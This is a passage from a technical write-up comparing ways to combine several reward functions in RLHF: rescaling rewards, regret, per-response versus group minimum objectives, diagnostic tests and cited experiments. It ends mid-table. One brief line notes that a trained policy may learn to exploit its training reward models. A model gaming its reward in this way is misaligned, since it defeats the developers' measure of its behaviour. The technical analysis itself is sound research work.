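ζ_k(x) = the average of log(π_k(y|x)/π0(y|x)) over the responses to x in the other members' data,

and multiply π_k(y|x) by exp(−ζ_k(x)) before taking the minimum. Each member's implicit reward is thus centred on responses that it did not train on. The correction fits their theory, which assumes a finite list of prompts that can recur in the data. A prompt from a new user will usually not appear there, which leaves nothing to average. The faster version of their method, which they used for most of their large experiments, takes the minimum one token at a time and leaves ζ out.

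### Standardising the spread

Dividing the centred reward by its standard deviation under π0 removes differences of scale as well, so multiplying r_2 by 2 or by 100 has no effect. The choice of standard deviation, rather than the range or another measure of spread, is still arbitrary.

Standardising can turn a trivial preference into a strong one. Suppose responses A and B are equally likely under π0, and one group scores them (1, 0) while the other scores them (0, 0.01). After centring alone, their lowest scores are −0.005 and −0.5, and the per-response policy at β = 0.1 chooses A 99% of the time. After standardising, the groups' scores are (1, −1) and (−1, 1), so both responses have a lowest score of −1 and the policy chooses each half the time. In a reward ensemble, standardising likewise magnifies the noise of a member whose scores for the responses barely differ.

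Scaling each group's rewards by one standard deviation for all prompts is less drastic than using a separate one for each prompt, since prompts that matter more to a group keep their larger reward gaps. It still treats every group as caring equally overall.

Many developers already standardise rewards, though not to fix this problem. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, samples several responses to each prompt, subtracts their average reward from each response's reward and divides the result by the rewards' standard deviation. (The "group" in its name is this batch of responses, not a group of people.) If the developer feeds GRPO the minimum of several rewards that aren't on a common scale, GRPO standardises only after the differences in scale have affected which reward is the minimum.

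### The chance of beating a reference answer

A Bradley-Terry reward has a natural unit, the chance of winning a comparison. Choosing a reference answer y_ref for each prompt turns every reward into a probability,

p_k(x,y) = σ( r_k(x,y) − r_k(x,y_ref) ).

A constant added to a reward function cancels when the reference answer's reward is subtracted from the response's. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues call a response "good" if it would beat the reference answer, and they train on log p_k(x,y), where p_k(x,y) is the chance that response y to prompt x is good under reward function k. They want the policy to make each response more likely in proportion to a power of this chance. RLHF multiplies the initial policy π0 by exp(reward/β), so a reward of log p_k gives the factor p_k^(1/β).

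The logarithm of p, the probability that a response beats the reference, levels off once the response is clearly better. If one response beats the reference 99% of the time and another 99.9%, training on raw rewards at β = 1 favours the second by an extra factor of 10, while training on log p favours it by a factor of 1.01. For responses worse than the reference, log p is close to linear in the raw reward, so improving them still increases log p.

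To combine several rewards, Wang, Nagpal and colleagues add the log-probabilities that the response is good on each property, instead of taking their minimum. If the judgements on each property are independent given the response, the sum is the log-probability that the response is good on all of them. For example, suppose one response wins 90% of the time on both helpfulness and harmlessness, and another wins 45% and 99%. Their raw rewards have equal sums, but under independence their chances of being good on both properties are 0.81 and 0.45. Taking the minimum would give 0.90 and 0.45. The minimum is an upper bound on the joint chance even when the judgements are not independent.

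They tested the sum with reward models of 220 million parameters and a small PaLM 2 policy. They counted a response as a win if it exceeded the untrained policy's median on both properties, and by this measure the sum beat the best weighted sum of raw rewards at every KL divergence they tried. The measure is close to what the method optimises. They did not test a minimum in place of the sum. In a further test on helpfulness, which bears more directly on the choice of zero, applying the log-sigmoid with zero as the reference for every prompt did worse than using the raw reward.

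The choice of reference answer can determine which response a policy gives most often. In the three-response example, if the developer uses A as the reference, both reward functions give A a 50% chance, and r_1 gives the lower chance for B and C. Both objectives, applied to log p, then produce policies that answer A 97% of the time. With B as the reference, both policies answer B 97% of the time. With C as the reference, the per-response policy answers C 82% of the time.

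Wang, Nagpal and colleagues treat the reference as a tuning parameter. For harmlessness they use variations of "I can't answer that", and for helpfulness the 85th percentile of the untrained policy's rewards on each prompt. When they combine the two, they choose lower percentiles. A low reference for one property makes its score level off early, so training concentrates on the other. The choice of reference therefore weights the properties against each other as well as putting their rewards on a common scale.

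The probability also hides how strong a preference is, much as the pooled fit does. It is above 99% whether a group's reward gap is 5 or 50, so a group with far more at stake gets nearly the same probability as one that merely chooses consistently.

### Regret

Regret measures how far a policy falls short of the best any policy could achieve under the same reward function. Minimising the largest regret is the same as optimising the group objective after subtracting each reward function's best attainable value, so the earlier method for finding worst-case weights still applies. Adding a constant to a reward function again has no effect, but rescaling the reward function also rescales its regret.

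Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, show why one might prefer regret even when the zero points are correct. Suppose a learner has to predict a number that is always 0.1 in one population and 0 or 1 with equal probability in another, and may answer only 0.3 or 0.6. Answering 0.3 gives an expected squared error of 0.04 in the first population and 0.29 in the second, while answering 0.6 gives 0.25 and 0.26. DRO chooses 0.6 because its worst-case error is lower. But 0.25 of the error in the second population is noise that no answer can remove. Minimising worst-case regret selects 0.3, which is at most 0.03 worse than the best available answer in either population, whereas 0.6 is up to 0.21 worse. Similarly, a group with hard prompts would dominate training under the group objective because its average reward is low,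 even if no policy could raise it.

They also give an example against using regret. Three models have losses of (0, 1), (0.5, 0.9) and (0.5 + ε, 0.4) on two populations, where ε is tiny. DRO picks the third model. Minimax regret picks the second, which has a loss ε lower than the third on the first population but 0.5 higher on the second. This happens because the first model, which nobody would choose, sets a standard of zero loss for the first population. If we delete that model, minimax regret also picks the third. Regret therefore depends on which policies count as available.

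With a KL penalty, the best attainable value under r_k on a prompt x is β log Z_k(x). A policy π's regret is its shortfall from this value. By the identity behind the exact RLHF solution, this regret equals β KL(π‖π_k), where π_k is the policy trained on r_k alone. Minimax regret therefore minimises the policy's largest KL divergence, averaged over prompts, from any single-reward policy.

Taking the minimum of several DPO policies' response probabilities, with no correction, measures each member's reward from that member's own best attainable value, because a DPO policy's implicit reward, β log(π_k/π0), equals r_k − β log Z_k(x). This is a risky zero point for a reward ensemble, since reward models are least reliable at their highest scores, and the reference policy's mean reward is a better one. Suppose π0 gives responses A and B 49.5% each and a junk response 1%, with r_1 = (1, 0, 0) and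 r_2 = (1, 0, 5). At β = 0.1 the best attainable values are 0.93 and 4.54. After subtracting them, the lowest score across the two members is −3.54 for A and −0.93 for the junk response, so the resulting policy nearly always answers with junk. Subtracting the mean rewards instead gives A a lowest score of 0.46 and the junk response −0.50, and the policy answers A.

### Regret with a range of plausible rewards

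Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, apply regret to a single learned reward r̂ that may be wrong. They start from a Wasserstein ball of distributions over reward functions and show that only the mean rewards matter. For each prompt, the plausible rewards s are those with

Σ_i |s_i − r̂_i| ≤ δ,

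where i runs over all possible responses. The set is separate for each prompt, as in the per-prompt objective. For a policy with probabilities π_i, the largest regret is

δ + max_i ( r̂_i − δπ_i ) − Σ_i π_i r̂_i.

The adversary can achieve this by using its whole budget to raise the reward of the single response with the largest r̂_i − δπ_i. The reward model rates this response highly, but the policy seldom gives it. An adversary that minimises the policy's value lowers the reward of the policy's most common response instead, so the worst-case value is Σ_i π_i r̂_i − δ max_i π_i.

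The best policy against the regret adversary gives each response other than the top one probability (r̂_i − t)/δ if its reward exceeds a threshold t, and zero otherwise. The top response gets the rest. The paper compares this allocation to filling a vessel with water. As δ grows, t falls and more responses receive some probability.

For r̂ = (1, 0.8, 0.2) and δ = 0.5, the threshold is 0.65 and the regret policy is (0.7, 0.3, 0), while the value-based policy is (0.5, 0.5, 0). At δ = 1.5, the regret policy is (0.56, 0.42, 0.02), while the value-based policy gives all three responses equal probability, so the reward model has no effect on it.

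Wang, Liu and Blanchet prove that if r̂ ranks the responses correctly, the regret policy has at least as high a true reward as the value-based one. This supports the regret policy less than it seems to, because when the ranking is correct, always giving the top response does better than either policy. The theorem mainly shows that the regret policy hedges less than the value-based one.

A language model can produce too many responses to list, so the training algorithm replaces the maximum with a smooth version and estimates it from samples. In effect, it adds a bonus to the GRPO reward of sampled responses that the adversary might pick. The budget δ grows as the policy moves away from π0, and the algorithm has no separate KL penalty.

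They trained a 0.5-billion-parameter policy on prompts from a public dialogue dataset. The proxy reward model agreed with a larger "gold" reward model on 85.7% of pairs. For each method, the table gives the highest gold reward reached during training and the proxy reward at the same point. The gold reward is given as an improvement over the initial policy, averaged over five seeds.

| Method | Peak gold reward | Proxy reward at that point |
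|---|---|---|
| Regret, smooth version with growing budget | 1.43 | 2.53 |
| GRPO | 1.27 | 2.80 |
| PPO | 1.20 | 2.35 |
| Regret, bonus to a single response | 1.17 | 2.42 |
| Ensemble mean less a penalty for disagreement | 1.00 | 2.66 |
| Ensemble mean | 0.94 | 2.55 |
| Worst-case value (DRO) | 0.79 | 2.55 |

Regret clearly beat worst-case value when both had the same information about the budget. Its advantage over ordinary GRPO was smaller and depended on the variant, and the version closest to the exact formula did worse than GRPO. The gold model also helped to set the initial budget and tune other settings, which would not be possible for a developer without a reliable gold reward. All the methods here handle errors in a reward model, so the results do not show how regret would work between groups of people.

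### Comparing satisfaction between people

The constants in an ensemble's reward functions are arbitrary results of training, so removing them loses nothing. When the reward functions represent groups of people, however, choosing the zero point and the unit involves a moral judgement. Comparisons show which of two responses a person prefers, but no number of them can show whether one person is happier with a response than another person is. Each method of putting rewards on a common scale makes a different assumption about this.

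| Remedy | When two groups count as equally well off | What counts as an equal gain |
|---|---|---|
| Subtract the mean | Both get the reference policy's average response | An equal rise in reward |
| Standardise | Both get the reference policy's average response | An equal number of that group's standard deviations |
| Chance of beating a reference answer | Both get the reference answer | An equal rise in the chance of winning |
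| Regret | Each gets its own best policy | An equal rise in reward |

These assumptions matter in the college chatbot example, where the reward gap is 5 for students who need the grant and 1 for the majority. Subtracting the mean keeps this ratio, but standardising removes it. Even the gap of 5 means only that these students choose the grant answer almost every time, and people can be just as consistent about a minor preference, such as one between typefaces.

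Regret also has a limitation, because it doesn't measure differences in the best reward each group can reach. Suppose one group can reach a reward of 1 and another can reach only 0.2, perhaps because the model handles its language badly. Both groups have zero regret at those levels, but a developer who wants to help the worst-off group would not consider them equal.

Evidence from outside the comparisons can settle some of this. A developer can ask people how serious a bad answer would be for them, or measure outcomes such as how many students receive a grant. If the reward functions already share a meaningful unit, such as the share of each group's questions answered correctly, the developer should not adjust them, because centring would erase the disadvantage that the group objective is meant to correct. Without such evidence, the developer can recompute the policy under two or three defensible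 zero points. If the preferred response changes, as in the three-response example, the outcome depends on the choice of zero point, which the developer should justify.

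## When the two objectives train different policies

The minimum is nonlinear, so taking it before averaging can give a different result from taking it after. *It's a matter of timescale* claims only that the best policies under the two orders can differ, while *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* calls the policies "significantly different" for any nonlinear utility. For the minimum of several rewards, the weaker claim is correct. In some realistic cases the per-response and group objectives train exactly the same policy, and in others neither trains a policy that plain averaging wouldn't.

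### The exact condition

The best per-response policy is proportional to π_group(y|x) exp(−D(x,y)/β). Here D(x,y), the disagreement gap, is the response's average reward under the worst-case weights minus its lowest reward. For an unrestricted policy, the two objectives therefore have the same optimal policy if and only if, for each prompt, D(x,y) is the same for every response that π0 can produce.

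*Proof.* If D is the same for every response to a prompt, the factor exp(−D/β) cancels when we rescale the probabilities to sum to one. Conversely, if the two policies are equal, their ratio is 1 for every response, so exp(−D/β) equals the rescaling constant for that prompt, and D is the same for every response to that prompt.

In the simplest case where the two objectives agree, one reward function is the lowest on every response. The adversary puts all the weight on that function, D is zero everywhere, and both objectives reduce to ordinary RLHF on it.

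The same is true of a set of reward functions that is already rectangular. It contains every function made by splicing its members together, including the one that gives each response its lowest score. In the running example, three responses are equally likely under π0, β = 0.1, r_1 = (1, 0, 0.4) and r_2 = (0, 1, 0.4). Adding r_3 = (0, 0, 0.4) does not change the per-response policy, but makes the group policy match it, so both give response C 96% of the time.

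The two objectives can also train the same policy when D is not zero. Suppose two prompts are equally common, and r_2 is 1 higher than r_1 for every response to the first prompt and 1 lower for every response to the second. Within each prompt the rewards differ only by a constant, so both objectives train the same policy as r_1 alone. The group value is still 0.5 higher than the per-response value. So a large difference between a policy's scores on the two objectives doesn't prove that they would train different policies.

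### The effect of the KL penalty

The two policies are similar when β is large because D enters only through exp(−D/β). In the running example, the per-response and group policies answer C with probabilities 0.96 and 0.16 at β = 0.1, 0.43 and 0.31 at β = 1, and 0.34 and 0.33 at β = 10.

The same formula gives a general bound. Let s be the difference between the largest and smallest D among the responses to a prompt. The odds of any set of responses then differ between the two policies by a factor of at most exp(s/β), which limits the difference in its probability to

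tanh( s/(4β) ).

In the example, s is 0.5, and the bounds at the three values of β are 0.85, 0.12 and 0.01. The actual differences are 0.81, 0.12 and 0.01, so the bound is nearly tight.

Even when β is large enough to keep both policies close to π0, the two objectives can change a response's probability in opposite directions. π0 gives C a probability of 0.33. At β = 1, the per-response objective raises it to 0.43 and the group objective lowers it to 0.31.

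### How good the compromise is

The size of the disagreement depends heavily on C's reward, which is 0.4 for both groups in the example. If that reward is c and there is no KL penalty, the per-response objective selects C whenever c is above 0, because A and B each have a lowest score of zero. The group objective selects C only when c is above 0.5, because an even mixture of A and B scores 0.5. The objectives therefore disagree when c is between 0 and 0.5, and both select C when it is above 0.5. When c is below 0, the per-response objective scores all mixtures of A and B equally, and the group objective selects the even mixture.

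The KL penalty smooths this out. The table gives the probability of C at β = 0.1.

| Value of C to both groups | Per-response policy | Group policy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.003 | 0.33 |
| 0.2 | 0.79 | 0.02 | 0.76 |
| 0.4 | 0.96 | 0.16 | 0.81 |
| 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.33 | 0.65 |
| 0.6 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| 0.8 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.09 |

D is 0.5 for A and B and 0 for C whatever the value of c, so at β = 0.1 the odds of C are 148 times higher under the per-response policy. This raises the probability of C substantially when A and B are otherwise slightly better than C, but has almost no effect when C is already clearly best. A smaller β can therefore also make the policies more similar. With c = 0.6, the difference in the probability of C is 0.12 at β = 1, rises to 0.42 at β = 0.1, and is below 0.001 at β = 0.01.

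### Deterministic policies

A deterministic policy always gives the same response to a prompt, so there are no different responses to average over on that prompt. With only one prompt, both objectives score the policy by the lowest reward of its single response, so they rank all deterministic policies in the same order. In the example, both rank C first, and the group policy's advantage comes entirely from randomising.

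If two equally common prompts both offer responses A, B and C, a policy no longer has to randomise to maximise the per-group objective. Answering A on one prompt and B on the other gives each group an average reward of 0.5, which beats the 0.4 from answering C on both. The per-response objective still selects C on both.

The outcome also depends on how the model generates text after training. Suppose a developer trains on the group objective with the single prompt, then deploys the model to always output its most likely response. A and B are tied at 0.42, so the model outputs the same one of them every time, giving one group a reward of 1 and the other 0. The lowest group average drops from 0.48 to 0. The per-response policy, deployed the same way, always outputs C, so its lowest group average stays at 0.4. The losses might cancel out over many prompts, but the training objective doesn't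 ensure this.

### Groups with separate prompts

So far every group's reward function has applied to every response, but often only one group's matters for a given prompt. Groups may ask about different things, or the prompt may name the group. If the policy is flexible enough to treat each prompt separately, it then doesn't have to trade one group's reward against another's.

In the running example, a policy that received the user's group as input would answer A to one group and B to the other almost every time, raising each group's average reward to nearly 1. That gain is far larger than the difference between the two robust objectives, one of which gives each group 0.40 and the other 0.48.

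With one relevant reward function per prompt, the minimum for each response is a minimum over a single number, so the per-response objective is the same as averaging. (This assumes that the developer scores each response only with the reward function of the group that asked. Taking the minimum over all the groups' scores would discard the group label and bring the conflict back.)

For the group objective, Ramesh and colleagues have a proof. They add the group's name or description to the prompt and maximise

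min_k E_{x∼P_k} [ E_y r_k(x,y) − β KL(π(·|x)‖π0(·|x)) ],

where P_k is the distribution of group k's prompts. The KL penalty sits inside the minimum. By the identity behind ordinary RLHF, a policy's score on any one prompt falls short of the best attainable by β KL(π‖π*), where π* is the ordinary RLHF policy for that prompt. Choosing π = π* makes the divergence zero on every prompt. Every group's score is then at its maximum at the same time, so the lowest of them is too, whichever group that is.

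The ordinary optimum, π*, is therefore also optimal for the worst case over groups. Ramesh and colleagues call it "the" optimal policy, but their argument shows only that it is one of the optima. If the highest achievable scores are 0.9 for one group and 0.3 for the other, a policy that scores 0.5 and 0.3 is also optimal, because the worst-case score is still 0.3. That policy would not maximise the average, because a lower score for any group lowers the average.

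Their Proposition 2 applies this result to DPO, which expresses the reward in terms of the optimal policy. Because the robust and ordinary problems share the policy π*, that expression stays the same. The proposition also claims that combining a robust policy step with ordinary reward learning produces their group-robust loss, which is the largest of the groups' DPO losses. The proof does not show this. Substituting an unchanged expression into the ordinary reward-learning loss gives ordinary DPO. The largest-group loss appears only if the reward-learning loss already contains a maximum over groups, as it does in the proof.

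With unlimited data and a flexible policy, taking the maximum over the groups' losses would not change the trained policy, because one policy minimises every group's loss at once. When the group-robust loss helps in practice, it must be because of limited data, limited capacity or incomplete training.

### The penalty outside the minimum

Putting the KL penalty inside or outside the minimum makes no difference when all the reward functions share the same prompts. *Projection Optimization* (2025), for instance, defines its max-min value with the penalty outside the minimum and states a guarantee with it inside. The position matters when the groups have separate prompts, because each group then has its own penalty.

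*Derivation.* Let p_k be group k's share of all prompts, and KL_k the average divergence on its prompts. With the penalty outside the minimum and worst-case weights λ_k, the policy maximises

Σ_k λ_k E_{x∼P_k} E_y r_k(x,y) − β Σ_k p_k KL_k.

The terms for group k involve only its own prompts. Dividing them by λ_k leaves an ordinary RLHF problem with the reward r_k and the penalty

β p_k/λ_k.

A group whose weight exceeds its share of the prompts gets a weaker penalty, so training moves the policy further from π0 on its prompts. The penalty is stronger for a group whose weight is below its share. If a group has no weight, the penalty is infinite and the policy stays at π0 on all its prompts. This happens when the group already does better under π0 than the worst-off group can do after training.

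Suppose one group supplies 80% of the prompts and another 20%. Each prompt has a good response worth 1 and a bad response worth 0, and β = 1. π0 gives the good response 50% of the time on the larger group's prompts and 20% of the time on the smaller group's. Averaging raises these rates to 73% and 40%, as does Ramesh and colleagues' form with the penalty inside. With the penalty outside, the worst-case weights are 0.58 and 0.42, the effective penalties are 1.38 and 0.47, and both groups get the good response 67% of the time.

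A developer who wants the groups to score equally should therefore put the penalty outside the minimum over groups. This lowers the larger group's score and moves the policy much further from π0 on the smaller group's prompts. If the reward model has seen little data from the smaller group, those are the prompts where moving away from π0 is least safe.

### Limited capacity brings the difference back

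The argument for separate prompts requires a policy that can improve on one group's prompts without getting worse on another's, but real networks share their parameters across all prompts. Ramesh and colleagues point out that practitioners sometimes adjust only the last layer of a language model, which leaves very few ways to treat groups differently.

In one experiment by Ramesh and colleagues, a policy with four parameters chooses among eight actions for two synthetic groups. The policy receives the group as an input, but it must use one set of parameters for both groups, and the ideal parameters are (1, 3, 1, 3) for one and (3, 1, 3, 1) for the other. They trained on 300 comparisons with each of 20 random seeds, in settings where the groups differed in size, in the distribution of responses, or in both. In all three settings, the group-robust losses gave a lower worst-group loss and a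 lower worst-group reward error than the ordinary losses. They also say that their method has no significant advantage over ordinary training when the groups are balanced and about equally hard to learn.

The standard demonstration comes from earlier work on classification. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) compared training on the average loss with training on the largest group loss. Each example belongs to one group and has one loss, so the per-response objective would reduce to the average loss here.

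Sagawa and colleagues used three datasets in which a misleading cue predicts the label most of the time. In Waterbirds, waterbirds usually appear against water, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. The task in CelebA is to identify hair colour in photographs of celebrities, and the smallest group is blond men. The task in MultiNLI is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and words such as "never" usually signal a contradiction. They fine-tuned ResNet50 for the images and BERT for the sentences, both standard networks at the time. The table gives test accuracy in per cent.

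| Training | Dataset | Worst group, averaging | Worst group, group objective | All examples, averaging | All examples, group objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Waterbirds | 60.0 | 76.9 | 97.3 | 97.4 |
| Standard | CelebA | 41.1 | 41.1 | 94.8 | 94.7 |
| Standard | MultiNLI | 65.7 | 66.4 | 82.5 | 82.0 |
| Strong parameter penalty | Waterbirds | 21.3 | 84.6 | 95.7 | 96.6 |
| Strong parameter penalty | CelebA | 37.8 | 86.7 | 95.8 | 93.5 |
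| Early stopping | Waterbirds | 6.7 | 86.0 | 93.8 | 93.2 |
| Early stopping | CelebA | 25.0 | 88.3 | 94.6 | 91.8 |
| Early stopping | MultiNLI | 66.0 | 77.7 | 82.8 | 81.4 |

Under standard training, both methods classified at least 99% of the training examples correctly in every group. A network with almost no training loss anywhere is close to optimal for both objectives, so the choice between them hardly affects what it learns. Sagawa and colleagues accordingly describe the two methods as performing similarly, although the group objective was 17 points better for the worst group on Waterbirds.

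They then made a perfect fit impossible. In some runs they raised the penalty on the squared size of the parameters from 0.0001 to 0.1 or 1, and in others they stopped training early. Now the network had to give something up, and the objectives gave up different things. With the strong penalty on Waterbirds, averaging got only 35.7% of the worst group's training examples right, while the group objective got 97.5%. The differences on new data were just as large. (A stronger parameter penalty did not help BERT on MultiNLI, which is why that row is missing.)

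A KL penalty applies to each prompt separately, so on its own it doesn't force the policy to trade one group against another. Sagawa and colleagues' parameter penalty does, because the groups share the parameters. Preference training is also less likely to reach a perfect fit in any meaningful sense, since people often disagree with themselves and each other about the same pair of responses. These are reasons to expect a difference between the objectives when a developer trains a small part of the network or stops after a short run, but we can't infer from Sagawa and colleagues' figures how large it would be for a language model.

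### A test before training

A developer can estimate from samples whether the choice of objective will matter. The estimate uses the fact that a policy's shortfall on the per-response objective is β KL(π‖π_resp). For the group policy, this equals the average over prompts of

E_y[D] + β log E_y[ exp(−D/β) ],

with y drawn from the group policy. If D varies little compared with β, this is about the variance of D divided by 2β. The steps are:

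1. Put the reward functions on a common scale.
2. Draw a batch of responses from π0 for each of a few hundred prompts and score every response with every reward function.
3. Find the weights λ that minimise β log[ mean of exp(Σ_k λ_k r_k/β) ], where the mean is over the responses to a prompt and the whole expression is averaged over prompts.
4. Weight each response in proportion to exp(Σ_k λ_k r_k/β), scaled so that the weights for each prompt sum to one. The weighted sample then imitates the group policy.
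5. Compute D for each response and put the weighted averages into the formula above.

In the running example the shortfall is 0.24. Training on the per-response objective improves that objective by only 0.16 over π0, so a developer who wanted it but trained on the group objective would have done better to keep π0. At β = 1 the shortfall is only 0.03, but this is still larger than the improvement from training, which is 0.02. Comparing the shortfall with the improvement is more useful than looking at its size alone, because both shrink as β grows.

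If the shortfall is small by that standard, the developer can use whichever objective is easier to train. If it is large, the developer can look at the responses with the highest and lowest D to see what the disagreement is about. One reward model may be plainly broken on those responses.

The test can miss disagreement over responses that π0 seldom gives. Imitating a policy at KL divergence d from π0 by reweighting samples takes, very roughly, exp(d) responses per prompt, or about 150 for a divergence of 5 and 22,000 for 10. If training will reach such large divergences, the developer can repeat the test partway through with responses from the current policy π, multiplying each weight by π0(y|x)/π(y|x) to correct for sampling from π instead of π0.

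### A test after training

Once there are two trained policies, the developer can score both on both objectives, using prompts that neither has seen. For each policy, average the lowest score of each response, then separately take the lowest of the average scores. Before the KL penalty, the running example gives:

| Policy | Average of the lowest scores | Lowest of the average scores |
|---|---|---|
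| Per-response | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Group | 0.06 | 0.48 |

Each policy scores higher than the other on its own objective, as expected when the objectives really differ and training succeeds. If one policy scores higher on both, the other probably trained badly or stayed closer to π0. Comparing their KL divergences from π0 helps to distinguish these explanations, because a policy that has moved further can score higher on both objectives before the KL penalty. If the two policies score nearly the same on each objective, the choice of objective made little difference.

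A claim of robustness is hard to judge from only one of these columns. A reader who didn't know that the group policy's average lowest score was 0.06 would take its 0.48 to be the better worst case.

Liu and colleagues used eight answers per prompt to estimate worst-case reward in their RLHF experiment. That is enough for both columns above, whose averages are taken over all the prompts together, but too few for the per-prompt objective, which needs an accurate average on every prompt. With eight answers from the group policy in the example, the expected lowest average is 0.36, although the true value is 0.48.

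The developer should also sample responses the way the deployed model will, because greedy generation removes the randomness that some policies rely on. When the rewards come from an ensemble, new reward models are better for evaluating the policy than the ones used in training, which it may have learned to exploit.

### Experiments that compare them

There appears to be no published experiment that trains a language model on both exact objectives with the same reward functions, though one could easily be in an appendix under another name. Studies usually compare one of the objectives with an average. For example, Coste and colleagues compare the lowest ensemble score with the mean and with the mean minus a variance penalty, but none of the three is a group objective.

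The cleanest comparison of the two orders comes from simulated control tasks in *AETDICE* (Kim, Suh and colleagues, 2026). The paper uses the sum of the logarithms of the returns, which penalises imbalance less harshly than the minimum does. Its three-action example closely resembles A, B and C. The best choice is an even mixture of the two extremes when averaging comes first, but the middle action when the logarithms come first.

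They then trained both versions on the same recorded data from a simulated taxi that serves two groups of passengers. When the utility applied to each episode, the taxi served both groups in every episode. When it applied to the averages, the taxi served only one group in each episode, and the group varied at random. In a maze task with three objectives, applying the utility to the averages gave higher expected returns but much more variation between episodes. The theory predicts these behaviours, and they appeared in trained networks as well as in exact solutions.

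In *Solving Non-rectangular Reward-Robust MDPs via Frequency Regularization*, Gadot, Derman and colleagues (2023) compared two kinds of adversary in a small decision problem. One had a separate budget for changing the rewards in each state, as in the per-prompt objective, and the other had a single budget for all states. They tested the trained policies on 1,000 reward functions with correlated random errors and averaged the worst 5% of the results. The policy trained against the single budget did better, and its results depended less on the size of the budget. The test suits the single budget, because a random draw is unlikely to be at its worst in every state at once.

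For language models, the nearest work combines rewards from groups whose data stay private. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment*, Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2025) trained a 2-billion-parameter model to predict how people in different countries answer survey questions. The model writes out a probability for each answer option or ranks the options, and each country's reward depends on how closely the output matches its own answers. One of their training rewards is the lowest country reward for each response, which is the per-response objective. Another is an adaptive rule that gives more weight to countries whose past rewards averaged low.

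In *APPA*, Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2026) developed the adaptive rule and tested it on two survey datasets with three models of 0.6 to 3 billion parameters. They report that it improved the worst-off group's alignment by up to 28% over plain averaging and kept overall alignment higher than the lowest-reward rule did in most configurations.

The adaptive rule resembles a group objective with a soft minimum. If h_k is a running average of group k's reward, the group's weight is proportional to exp(−h_k/0.1), so a group whose average is 0.1 below another's gets about 2.7 times the weight. An adversary minimising the weighted average of the h_k would choose the same weights if it were penalised 0.1 per unit of KL divergence from equal weights.

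For several reasons, the result does not settle the question. The rule switches to plain averaging once the groups' rewards on each question are nearly equal. It also passes the weighted rewards through a formula that shrinks them by a factor of roughly the number of groups, so the same β restrains the policy more unless the training code rescales the rewards. Two of the rewards in the 2025 paper's formulas are distances, for which zero is a perfect match, so taking the lowest would select the best-served country unless the code reverses the sign.

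The prediction task also makes the objectives more alike, because a model that writes out probabilities can always write a compromise between two countries' answers. If the reward is one minus a convex distance, such as the Wasserstein distance, replacing a random choice between two outputs with their average never lowers any country's expected reward. Randomising therefore has no advantage on any single question, and without a KL penalty the per-response and per-prompt objectives have the same best value. The per-response and group objectives can then differ only because of trade-offs between questions.

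A decisive comparison requires prompts on which a compromise is possible but clearly worse than an even lottery, like C when it is worth between 0 and 0.5. The film-review task of Chakraborty and colleagues would not work, because a short positive review satisfies both groups. Contested questions, on which each side wants its own case made well and a neutral answer satisfies neither side much, would be more likely to reveal a difference between the two policies.

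## Training on the lowest reward for each response

The per-response objective is ordinary RLHF with min_k r_k(x,y) in place of a single reward, so a developer can train on it with existing code. For a reward ensemble, the procedure is:

1. Train K reward models to estimate the same reward. They can differ only in their random seeds, or they can start from different pretrained models.
2. Put their scores on a common scale, for example by subtracting each model's average score for the reference policy's responses to the same prompt.
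3. Sample responses from the current policy π and score each one with all K models.
4. Keep the lowest score for each response.
5. Pass these scores to PPO, GRPO or another policy optimiser, with the usual KL penalty, and return to step 3.

The optimiser treats each response's lowest score as a fixed number, so it doesn't have to differentiate through the minimum. The lowest score of a single response is exact, so small batches don't bias the estimate, although they would under the group objective. Each response requires K reward evaluations. A developer can avoid most of that computation by putting K output heads on one shared network, but then errors in the shared part affect every head.

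### Softer rules

The minimum ignores everything except the lowest score. Coste and colleagues also tried a variance-weighted rule, which scores a response by

mean − w × variance,

where both run over the K scores for that response and w sets the degree of caution. It penalises disagreement in either direction, and this has an odd consequence. If one member's score is already more than 1/(2w) above the mean, raising it further lowers the result, because the variance grows faster than the mean. Neither the minimum nor the mean ever falls when a member's score rises.

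The soft minimum, −τ log E[exp(−r/τ)], avoids that problem. It follows from Hahami and colleagues' adversary, which is penalised for moving away from equal weights.

*Derivation.* Let the adversary give member k the weight q_k, and charge it τ times the KL divergence of q from equal weights. It minimises

Σ_k q_k r_k + τ Σ_k q_k log(K q_k).

Let q* be the weights proportional to exp(−r_k/τ). Substituting log q*_k shows that the cost equals

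−τ log [ (1/K) Σ_k exp(−r_k/τ) ] + τ KL(q‖q*).

Only the second term depends on the adversary's choice. It is zero at q = q*, which leaves the soft minimum.

The soft minimum lies between the lowest score and the mean, with the upper bound following from Jensen's inequality. Keeping only the largest exponential in the sum gives another upper bound, τ log K above the lowest score, so the soft minimum converges to the lowest score as τ goes to zero. As τ grows, exp(−r/τ) approaches 1 − r/τ and the soft minimum approaches the mean. The first correction to the mean is −variance/(2τ), so the variance-weighted rule with w = 1/(2τ) approximates the soft minimum when τ is large compared with the spread of the scores. Hahami and colleagues point out that the two are identical if the rewards are normally distributed.

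When τ equals β, as in the work of Hahami and colleagues, training on the soft minimum multiplies π0(y|x) by the harmonic mean of the factors exp(r_k/β). Training on the mean score multiplies it by their geometric mean, and training on the lowest score multiplies it by the smallest factor. In the running example with responses A, B and C and β = 0.1, the probability of C is 0.93 under the harmonic mean, 0.16 under the geometric mean and 0.96 under the minimum. The soft minimum can therefore have almost the same effect as the true minimum when the members' scores differ by many times β.

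Uncertainty about the reward doesn't by itself justify caution. Hahami and colleagues show that a Bayesian treatment, which averages over the possible rewards without an adversary, leads to the same formula with both signs reversed, β log E[exp(r/β)]. This raises the score of responses on which the reward models disagree. The pessimistic version also assumes that optimisation will favour responses that the reward models overrate.

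### Five members and three responses

Suppose five reward models score three responses to the same prompt as follows.

| Response | Scores | Mean | Mean − 0.5 × variance | Soft minimum, τ = 1 | Soft minimum, τ = 0.1 | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
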